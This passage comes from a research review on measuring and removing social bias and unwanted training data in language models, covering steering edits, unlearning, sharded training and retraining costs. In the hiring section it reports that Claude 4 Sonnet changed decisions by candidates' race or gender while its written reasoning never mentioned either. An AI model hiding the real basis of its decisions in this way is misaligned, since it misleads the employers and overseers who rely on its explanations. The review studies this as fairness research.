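Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction from the vectors of neutral words, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the corrected vectors still encoded the stereotype. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "she" before the correction, such as "petite" and "sassy", and the 500 that had leaned most towards "he", such as "burly" and "rookie". They excluded words that are gendered by definition, like "mother".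 A clustering program then sorted the 1,000 corrected vectors into two groups without using gender labels.

The two groups matched the words' original leanings in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the correction and about 50% by chance. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original leanings of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the correction. They repeated both tests on vectors that another team had trained from scratch to collect gender in a single number that users could discard. Clustering still identified the leanings of 85.6% of those words, and the classifier identified 96.5%.

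The arithmetic of the correction explains why so much survived. Removing a direction v from two vectors x and y changes their dot product, which measures how similar they are, to

x′ · y′ = x · y − (x · v)(y · v)

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.6, and a component of 0.3 each along the gender direction v. Removing that component lowers their dot product to 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51, and their similarity to 0.56 once the vectors are rescaled to length 1. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could therefore learn to favour men based on such words, without using "he" or "she".

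Gonen and Goldberg chose the most strongly gendered words, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. LEACE, which came four years later, removes more than this correction did, but its guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and Gonen and Goldberg used a non-linear one.

### Fair answers and biased associations

Chatbots show a similar gap. After the original training, developers train them further on human ratings of their answers, partly to stop racist and sexist remarks. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied eight models trained this way, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 Chat, all since superseded. GPT-4 looked almost perfect on existing bias tests. When a question gave too little information to single anyone out, 98% of the time GPT-4 correctly answered that it couldn't tell.

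Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words such as "woman" and "science". Their version gives the model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two names or group labels next to each. Call the groups a and b, and the words stereotypically linked to them A and B. If N(a, A) is the number of words from A that the model pairs with a, then

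bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

A score of 0 means the word pairings show no stereotype, and a score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype. In one trial, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" with seven others, five of them in science and mathematics. The score for that trial is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another trial, it paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

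Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The test format probably exaggerates the strength of the bias, because when a model must choose between two labels, a slight leaning can produce the same choice every time. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to race, and the scores were lower when the test used typically African names instead.

The team's decision test is closer to practical use. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the weddings workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and candidates with typically white names for higher-status ones. The decisions were less biased than the associations, but the two were related.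 When Bai and colleagues put both tests in one prompt, a rise of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Part of that link may come from the combined prompt, because the model made its decision just after writing out the associations.

Much of the bias disappeared when the prompt described only one person. GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science and 100% of the time that she should study the humanities. An audit that presents candidates one at a time may therefore miss a bias that appears when the model has to divide jobs or tasks between them.

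### Judgements from dialect

A model can also react to a writer's race when the prompt doesn't mention it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and standard American English versions with the same meaning. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers followed each tweet with words such as "a person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They also tested unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since real applicants rarely write the same thing.

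The adjectives that the models linked to African American English most closely resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that a study recorded among Americans in 1933. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more favourable adjectives, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable ones. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general dislike of non-standard writing couldn't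 explain the results.

To see what training on human ratings had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which had. They scored how favourable the models' top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans directly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging from dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the improvement in the direct answers was statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training widened the gap between what the models express openly and what they infer from dialect, and the table supports this. They also write that models with such training show stronger hidden prejudice, but the evidence for that is weaker. The strength of the dialect stereotypes rose only from 0.153 to 0.187, which could easily be chance.

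Later studies suggest that newer models still have the problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used the same paired tweets but had models rate each writer on a graded scale. The bias was greater when the models were given both versions together, which fits Bai and colleagues' results on relative decisions. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in the dialect still relied on stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but in a more positive tone than the human texts used for comparison. A test for hostile language alone would miss these stereotypes.

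*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is one of the few studies to try a correction for dialect. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models rated "I'm going to stay in my room" as more probable than "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, all six favoured continuations in standard English. The researchers used causal tracing to find the layers that carried this preference, then added a dialect direction to their activity as the model ran. This shifted the preference more than prompting or training a small set of added weights did. The test only measures the model's own wording, though. A model that continues in a user's dialect might still judge its speakers harshly.

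### The hiring experiments

The best evidence that an edit can still work in unfamiliar situations comes from simulated hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models to act as recruiters and decide whether to interview a candidate. They used 111 real IT résumés and changed only the details that signalled the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3).

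Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. These instructions seemed to work when the prompt gave no details about the employer: interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all the open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral rose from 2 to 11 points, and the commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, setting and instruction reached 15.

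Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gap, but it stayed about the same after they deleted the statements. The gap disappeared in the Meta setting when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

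Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who read the explanations would therefore see no sign of the bias.

Since instructions had failed, the researchers edited the models' internal activity. They started from short computer-written scenarios unrelated to the résumés and, at each layer, computed the average activity for each group. The difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, gives a direction u of length 1. The edit then moves every activity vector x to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

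x′ = x − (x · u − b)u

In the earlier example, u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), so x · u = 2. If the group averages lie at 1 and 2 along u, their midpoint is b = 1.5, and the corrected vector is x′ = (2, 1) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 0.6). Plain projection would have set the component along u to zero, a value it may never normally take in the model. When Karvonen and Marks tried plain projection on Gemma 3, the model could no longer give valid answers.

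They applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and every token. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1 point. In settings that had shown no bias, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit didn't achieve equality by making the models accept or reject nearly everyone. The cost in general ability, measured on MMLU, varied:

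| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The edit also worked on a cue that wasn't used to build it. In one test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit removed most of the gap. Gonen and Goldberg found no such carry-over in word vectors. The edit also did better than an earlier attempt on two smaller models, which, according to Karvonen and Marks, removed about half the racial bias and adapted poorly to new prompts.

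Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open-weight models, because their method needs access to a model's internal activity. Their prompts mostly lacked job descriptions, and they tested only two racial groups and two genders. They didn't test dialect. Each decision concerned a single candidate, the format in which Bai and colleagues found less bias. Karvonen and Marks also say that the edit aims to keep race and gender from affecting decisions, and that the model may still associate nurses with women.

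The direction of the bias can also differ between settings. GPT-4 steered candidates with Black names towards lower-status jobs in Bai and colleagues' test, while GPT-4o and the other models here favoured Black candidates. A correction that always pushes a model towards one group would reduce the bias in one of these settings and increase it in the other. Moving both groups to a midpoint avoids this problem.

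Telling a model to check its own answers is no more reliable than telling it to be fair. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's average score on a mix of bias and general ability tests fell by 9.5 points when it was prompted to correct itself. After training in self-correction, the average rose from 52.3 to 81.5. Some of those tests are standard bias benchmarks, so the gain may not carry over to settings like Karvonen and Marks's.

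### When one correction disturbs another bias

Most studies of a gender correction measure only gender bias. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) corrected ten models for one kind of bias at a time and measured bias about gender, race, religion and profession. They used StereoSet items in which one sentence follows another. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the stereotype is "He doesn't speak English" and the anti-stereotype is that he went to college and teaches.

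The study compared four methods: BiasEdit, an instruction in the prompt, and two versions of direction removal, one at the next-to-last layer and one at the last five layers. Testing each method on ten models and four target biases required 160 experiments. StereoSet's combined score, which rewards both fairness and sensible language, improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of them. For the three biases that each experiment did not target, the score worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases. Corrections aimed at race, for instance, lowered the combined score for profession by an average of 3.2 points.

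Some of the damage was to language ability, so a lower combined score doesn't always mean more prejudice. The stereotype score on its own fell for the targeted bias in these shares of experiments:

| Method | Experiments with a lower stereotype score |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| Direction removal, last five layers | 42.5% |
| Direction removal, one layer | 35.0% |

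Any fall counted as a success, even if the model's score was already below the neutral 50. BiasEdit also had the advantage of editors trained on StereoSet items. Even so, its results varied far more between models than Xu and colleagues had found with single sentences.

The two teams carried out direction removal differently, which may explain why its poor results seem to conflict with the hiring experiments. Chand and colleagues computed one direction from the final layer, using short phrases such as "Black person" and "White person", and removed it from other layers. Karvonen and Marks computed a separate direction for each layer from whole scenarios, and they moved activity to a midpoint instead of zero. The StereoSet results are therefore better evidence against a crude edit than against editing internal activity in general.

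Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap. In Western training text, religion often appears together with ethnicity, gender roles and particular jobs, so an edit to one is likely to disturb the others. Religion did show the largest swings in both directions, but it had only 78 test items, so a few changed answers could produce a large swing. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) provides partial support from much smaller models. Repeated projection aimed at gender lowered their overall bias, but aiming it at race didn't and also reduced accuracy.

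An edit can also shift bias unintentionally. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) changed single facts about people, such as citizenship or gender, and looked for effects on other facts. They tested ordinary further training, MEMIT (the fact-editing method that barely affected gender bias in the DAMA study) and MEND (an older method whose editor networks BiasEdit adapts).

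Before any edit, GPT-J picked the right field of work for 24% of the people in one test. After researchers changed a person's recorded gender, the figure fell to 17% with further training, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. Facts about other people changed as well. When MEND changed one person's citizenship, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries, while its confidence about North Americans held up better.

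Three human raters compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J had written before and after MEMIT edits. They found significantly more sexism after edits to gender, and more xenophobia and racism after edits to citizenship. After one edit changed the physicist Arthur Schawlow from male to female, the model described him as "a female cat". Edits to a person's field of work produced no significant increase in any of these, so the disruption from editing doesn't fully explain the increases. However, few of the gender edits they rated changed women to men, and the models are old and relatively small. The finding still matters for editing facts about people, because the usual checks count every unintended change equally and wouldn't reveal that the damage falls more on some groups.

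### After further training

Erased text often returns when someone trains an edited model further, but there is little direct evidence on whether further training also undoes a bias correction. The closest result comes from LEACE's test on biographies, where refitting only the final classifier undid about two-thirds of the improvement. The edited vectors stayed fixed in that test, but further training of a whole model could change them too.

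*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* reports that its correction transfers between variants of the same model, and concludes from this that biases form during the original training and persist through later fine-tuning. If so, a user who fine-tunes a corrected model might bring back some of the bias, since the correction changes only part of what the model learned in its original training. The experiment doesn't test this, because it measures only how durable the bias is.

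*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) points out that several studies credit a drop in bias to training on debiased text but compare the result only with the original model. Training on ordinary text might also have changed the score, so a proper test would need a model trained that way as a control. To find out whether a correction lasts, researchers would have to give the corrected and uncorrected models the same further training and then compare them.

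A model may also acquire biases that no earlier correction could have covered. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases as they make decisions and learn from the results. A company that corrects a model once and then lets it allocate jobs or loans would need to keep testing it.

### What should an unbiased model do?

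Nearly all these tests penalize a model for treating two groups differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that different treatment is sometimes correct or desirable. The United States military draft, for example, applies only to men, and a model that denies this is wrong. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences.

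They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half call for treating them the same. One describes a clothing shop that bans its employees from wearing anything on their heads, and asks whether it might refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because US employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice, which protects the hijab. Let A be the number of questions in the first half on which the model picks the right group, and E the number in the second half on which it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

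difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + E)

A model that picks the right group 600 times and wrongly picks a group 200 times scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness. Guessing at random gives about 0.33 on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely more than 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers added four published instructions against bias to the prompts of three larger models, difference awareness fell in almost every case. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged the models to notice differences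 led them to also distinguish between groups when they shouldn't have.

These were changes to prompts, so they don't prove that edits to a model do the same harm. But DAMA, which edits a model's weights, did similar harm to LLaMA 7B by removing most of the effect of factual gender along with the stereotype. Karvonen and Marks checked general knowledge after their edit but didn't ask questions whose answers depend on race or gender.

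Wang and colleagues also explain why researchers can't settle on one target. They distinguish questions about how the world is from questions about how it should be, and both from tests that measure an association without specifying which of the two the model should reflect. Four questions about nurses illustrate the difference:

| Question | What a fair answer requires |
|---|---|
| Are women overrepresented among nurses? | The actual figures, which differ by sex |
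| Which of two equally qualified applicants should get a nursing job? | On most views, no preference by sex |
| Should hospitals make a special effort to recruit men as nurses? | A position on affirmative action |
| Is "he" or "she" more likely after "the nurse said that"? | A decision on whether to reflect the profession as it is or as it should be |

An edit that hides gender from the model could help with the hiring question but ruin the answer about overrepresentation. The question about recruitment has no agreed answer, and many people would also dispute the answers to Wang and colleagues' questions on affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Half of their question sets are specific to the United States. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they share and generally not to average the scores.

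StereoSet belongs with the last row. Under its neutral score of 50, the stereotype and the anti-stereotype are equally acceptable, regardless of the facts or the model's purpose. Bai and colleagues also don't want to remove every association, because a model that didn't know a stereotype couldn't recognise it in someone else's writing.

A correction written into the weights applies to every question the model receives. Karvonen and Marks's edit is instead applied while the model runs, so an employer could in principle turn it on for screening résumés and off for a question about the military draft.

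## What does retraining achieve that editing does not?

Retraining without the deleted documents produces weights that those documents cannot have influenced. No edit described so far can guarantee this, because an edit changes a model that has already learned from them.

### The guarantee and its price

A document's influence is hard to remove after training because each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps left behind. A document that the model sees early on therefore affects every later step, including steps that use other documents. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that nobody has an efficient way to trace these effects through a large network. Retraining without the document avoids the problem because the document never affects the new model's weights.

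The guarantee that the removed data did not influence the retrained model depends on how the developer trained it. Nobody can confirm it by inspecting the weights, because two runs on different data could in principle produce the same ones. A rights-holder who wants proof therefore needs evidence of what the developer trained on. The guarantee also fails if the developer takes a shortcut, such as starting from the old weights or training on synthetic text that the old model wrote.

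Retraining a leading model is very expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on the final training runs of its 2024 models. This was a tenth of the roughly $5 billion it spent on computing for research and development, most of which went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A developer who retrains an existing model already knows which settings work, so the smaller figure is the better guide to the cost of retraining. For single models, Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds, using the research group Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, that the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Training also produces large emissions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 emitted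 the equivalent of 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide.

Smaller companies pay much less. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about $30 million on final training runs over twelve months, according to Denain and Wu's figures. Small research models cost even less. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in three days with 512 chips. That would cost between $55,000 and $110,000 at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

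Repeated removal requests multiply the cost of retraining, because each run removes only the texts the developer knew about when it started. If a run costs $200 million and a new request arrives every month, a developer who honours each one separately will spend $2.4 billion a year. Handling a year's requests in one run cuts this to $200 million, but some rights-holders then wait a year or more while the old model stays in use. After each run, the developer also has to repeat the chatbot training and safety tests, and customers who built products on the old model have to move to the new one.

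### Text that comes back after retraining

Even retraining a model from scratch without a text may not stop it from producing that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

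To find out why, Liu and colleagues picked some of these sequences at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. A genealogy website, for instance, had used the same questions about origins and coats of arms for many surnames. Deleting the text about the McSweeney family left almost identical text about other families, so the model only had to insert the right name.

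Stricter deletion rules worked better but removed more of the training text. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with any of the sequences, the retrained model completed only about 1% of them. Those were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having memorised anything. But this rule removed about 31% of all the training text. A ten-token rule removed only 1.6%, though the retrained model could complete more of the sequences. The 31% figure comes from trying to remove more than 100,000 sequences at once, and a request about one song would remove far less text.

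The 40% figure is a poor forecast for novels because much of what these models had memorised was boilerplate, which exists in many slightly different versions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment's design on a different model, also finds that software licences are especially common among the memorised sequences. A 25-token continuation is also only half the length that researchers normally accept as evidence of memorisation. Hit songs are more at risk than novels because their lyrics appear across the web with different spellings and line breaks. A developer who deletes only exact copies before retraining may end up with a model that can still reproduce the chorus.

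Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can assemble a text from altered copies. They took passages of about 250 tokens that were too new for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. They then continued training existing models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these copies. When they replaced about half the tokens at random, in different places each time, even the smallest model learned to recite the original passage. This exposes a weakness in the *goldfish loss*, a way of preventing memorisation by skipping some tokens during training. If the data contains several copies of a text and training skips different tokens in each, the model can still learn all of it.

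Short excerpts were much less effective. The models mostly failed to reconstruct the passage from chunks of 25 tokens surrounded by random ones, and only some succeeded with chunks of 100. A model is therefore unlikely to reconstruct a whole chapter from brief quotations in reviews. The training sets were also artificial, built by people who had the full text, and the researchers found no case in which ordinary web data had the same effect.

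Retraining guarantees that the deleted sequences did not influence the new weights, but other documents with nearly the same words did. A publisher who wants the model to stop reciting a song needs either a more thorough search for copies before retraining or a filter on the output after it.

### Resistance to further training

Erased text often returns when someone trains an edited model a little further. Models that never had the material resist this much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts about dangerous biology. They edited some of the ordinary models with *circuit breaking*, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity when it reads unwanted material. Then they tried to teach all the models the missing biology.

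The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times what earlier methods applied after training had withstood. The researchers also trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology did not change. The Wikipedia result matters more for copyright, because many users fine-tune a model on their own harmless documents without trying to recover a novel.

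These experiments tested knowledge of a subject rather than the ability to recite a text. Any model will learn a novel if someone trains it on the novel for long enough, even if the developer left it out of the original training data. The advantage of filtering is that whoever does this has to supply the text, whereas an edited model may recover the text without being given all of it.

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps explain the difference between retraining and editing. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. To make the bilingual model forget Korean, they trained it to match the reference model's predictions on both languages, the best possible target for unlearning, until the two models were almost indistinguishable. When they then trained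 it on Korean again for up to 500 steps, it recovered the language far faster than the reference model could learn it.

A third model, started from random weights and trained on the same reference predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to make a model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The bilingual model and the new one had learned to give practically the same answers, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean must come from what the old weights still contained. An edited model could therefore match a retrained one on every output score in a benchmark such as MUSE and still contain the copyrighted text.

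### Training a new model on an edited one

Lee and colleagues turned this finding into a method. *Distillation* means training one model to reproduce another's predictions, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. Lee and colleagues first edited a model with an unlearning method, then distilled it into a new model that started from random weights. The unlearning methods they tried were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and one that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards pure guessing. In every case, the new model resisted relearning better than the edited one, and in some cases nearly as well as a model retrained without the material.

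A new model can be no better than its teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU-edited model got 62% of additions and subtractions right, compared with 80% for the guessing method, and still solved 6.8% of multiplications and divisions, compared with 1.3%. Distillation improved its resistance too, but by less.

Starting from random weights costs nearly as much as full retraining, so the researchers also tried damaging the edited model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

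θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_edited + α × β × noise

When α is 0, the weights don't change. As α grows, the old weights shrink and random noise of strength β replaces them. When both are 1, the model starts from scratch. Distillation then continues until the damaged model recovers at least 95% of the edited model's performance on the material to be kept. More damage makes the model more resistant but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a retrained model with 60–80% of the compute used for retraining.

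The developer also doesn't have to find every copy of the unwanted material, because Lee and colleagues needed to label only about 0.01% of the training data. This would help with a song that appears on hundreds of web pages. However, they tested the removal of whole abilities from small models and did not check whether a distilled model could recite a text. When they moved to Gemma 2 2B, an existing Google model, its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88 points. They suspect it fell because they repaired the model with only about 0.015% of the amount of data used in its original training.

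Distillation also lacks the guarantee that retraining gives. The new model learns from the predictions of an edited model that was originally trained on the text, so some of the text's influence could carry over. In these experiments, the distillation data also included the unwanted material. A developer who did the same with a novel would be giving the new model the novel as input, though training it to match the edited model's predictions instead of the author's words.

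### Keeping the data apart from the start

A developer who expects removal requests can prepare for them before training. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which divides the training data into *shards* and trains one model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. To answer a question, the system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, and the guarantee for that document is as strong as after full retraining.

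The method also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time and saves the weights before each addition. Retraining can then restart from the last saved weights that predate the document. If the document is in the final slice, nearly all the training can be kept. If it is equally likely to be in any slice, this saves about a third of the training on average.

The benefit shrinks as requests accumulate. With S shards and k documents to remove, scattered at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

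S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^k]

With 20 shards, removing one document affects one shard, but removing eight affects about 6.7 and removing eighteen affects about 12. If each shard has 50 slices, retraining should be about 4.4 times as fast as a full run for eight documents and 2.5 times as fast for eighteen. Bourtoule and colleagues report speed-ups of 4.63 times for eight requests on shopping records and 2.45 times for eighteen on photographs of house numbers.

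By this formula, sharding helps little when the text to remove is a well-known song. Jha and colleagues found matches for "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of a fairly small collection. If those documents were scattered over 20 shards, every shard would almost certainly contain at least one, and the developer would have to retrain everything. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that is likely to attract removal requests, which would help if the developer could find all the copies of a song in advance and put them in one shard.

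Each model is also trained on only a fraction of the data. This lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on the shopping records and house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, accuracy fell by more than 19 points, and retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the loss to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model. All these systems sorted images or records into categories. A language model depends much more on the breadth of its training text, so twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the text would probably write worse than one trained on all of it.

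FlexOlmo keeps the data apart inside a single language model. Shi and colleagues first trained a model on public web text. The owner of a private collection then takes a copy, adds a new module to each layer and trains only these modules on the collection, while everything else in the model stays fixed. Owners can do this separately, without showing anyone their data. In the finished model, a component called a *router* chooses the most suitable modules for each token x and adds up their outputs:

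output = Σ wᵢ × Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ is the module trained on collection i, and wᵢ is its weight in the router. When an owner withdraws, the developer deletes Mᵢ and its router entry and does not need to retrain.

The researchers built a version with public text and seven simulated private collections, including news, creative writing and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the model trained on public text alone. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but left its performance on unrelated tasks largely unchanged, while the edits to finished models all had more effect on abilities they weren't meant to change.

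Training on each collection separately lowers quality somewhat. In a smaller test with four collections, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a similar model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice the computing and 46.3 with the same amount. The score of 52.4 reflects an optional step that adjusts the router for all the modules at once, using public documents chosen because they resemble each private collection. After that step, the rest of the router may keep a faint trace of an owner who leaves. The version without it scored 51.3, and removal from that version is more likely to be complete.

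A module can leak its training text until its owner withdraws it. To measure this, the researchers gave the models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and generated ten continuations of each. A model containing only the mathematics training reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost exactly, and FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which had never seen the collection, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings allow only one continuation. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a form of training that limits how much any single document can affect the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this limit cannot be zero, because the model would then learn nothing.

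FlexOlmo suits a newspaper with a large archive better than a songwriter with one hit, because an owner needs enough text to train a module. Removing the module doesn't remove copies of the same text from the public data or from someone else's collection. If the developer has published the weights, people who downloaded the module can keep using it. A company can't apply SISA or FlexOlmo to what a finished model has already learned, because both depend on keeping the data separate during training.

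### Retraining against bias

All these methods begin with documents that somebody can identify. For a stereotype there are none, so a developer would have to choose new proportions for the training text. Suppose that 1,000 sentences in a training set refer to a nurse with a pronoun, 900 of them with "she" and 100 with "he". Here are some ways to correct them:

| Aim | Change to the training text | "She" / "he" afterwards |
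|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, by deletion | Delete 800 sentences with "she" | 100 / 100 |
| Equal numbers, by gender-swapping | Add a copy of every sentence with the gender reversed | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| A workforce that is 85% female | Delete 333 sentences with "she" | 567 / 100 |

Each row would produce a different retrained model, and nothing about the original model determines which one is the right standard for judging an edit. A developer could choose a row, publish the choice and train a small reference model on the resulting data. Other people could then check whether an edit does what the developer intended, though they might still disagree with that goal.

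Deletion quickly becomes wasteful, since it removes 80% of the sentences in the first row and the developer would have to do something similar for every profession, nationality and religion. Gender-swapping keeps all the text, but it is harder than replacing one list of words with another. "Her" can become either "his" or "him", names need counterparts, and a swapped sentence about a pregnancy or a named politician may be false. A model trained on the swapped text would also have trouble answering correctly that most nurses are women, since the text would no longer show it.

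Limisiewicz and colleagues came closest to comparing retraining with editing when they trained LLaMA 7B further on randomly chosen pronouns. This reduced the model's bias more than their edit did but nearly doubled its perplexity. Because they started from an already trained model, the result doesn't show what training on balanced text from the beginning would do.

Retraining from scratch doesn't guarantee that bias is removed either. In Gonen and Goldberg's tests, word vectors trained from scratch to confine gender to a single removable number still grouped words by stereotype. Those vectors came from a changed training method applied to unchanged text, but training on balanced text could leave the same groupings. Reversing the pronouns in a sentence about a nurse and a receptionist leaves the two words side by side, so a model can still learn to group them.

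O'Brien and colleagues discuss two attempts from 2025, by Maini and others and by Li and others, to train models on data without toxic and other harmful material. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues then tested some of the models from the first attempt and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, although the same kind of test had shown a clear advantage for filtering out biology.

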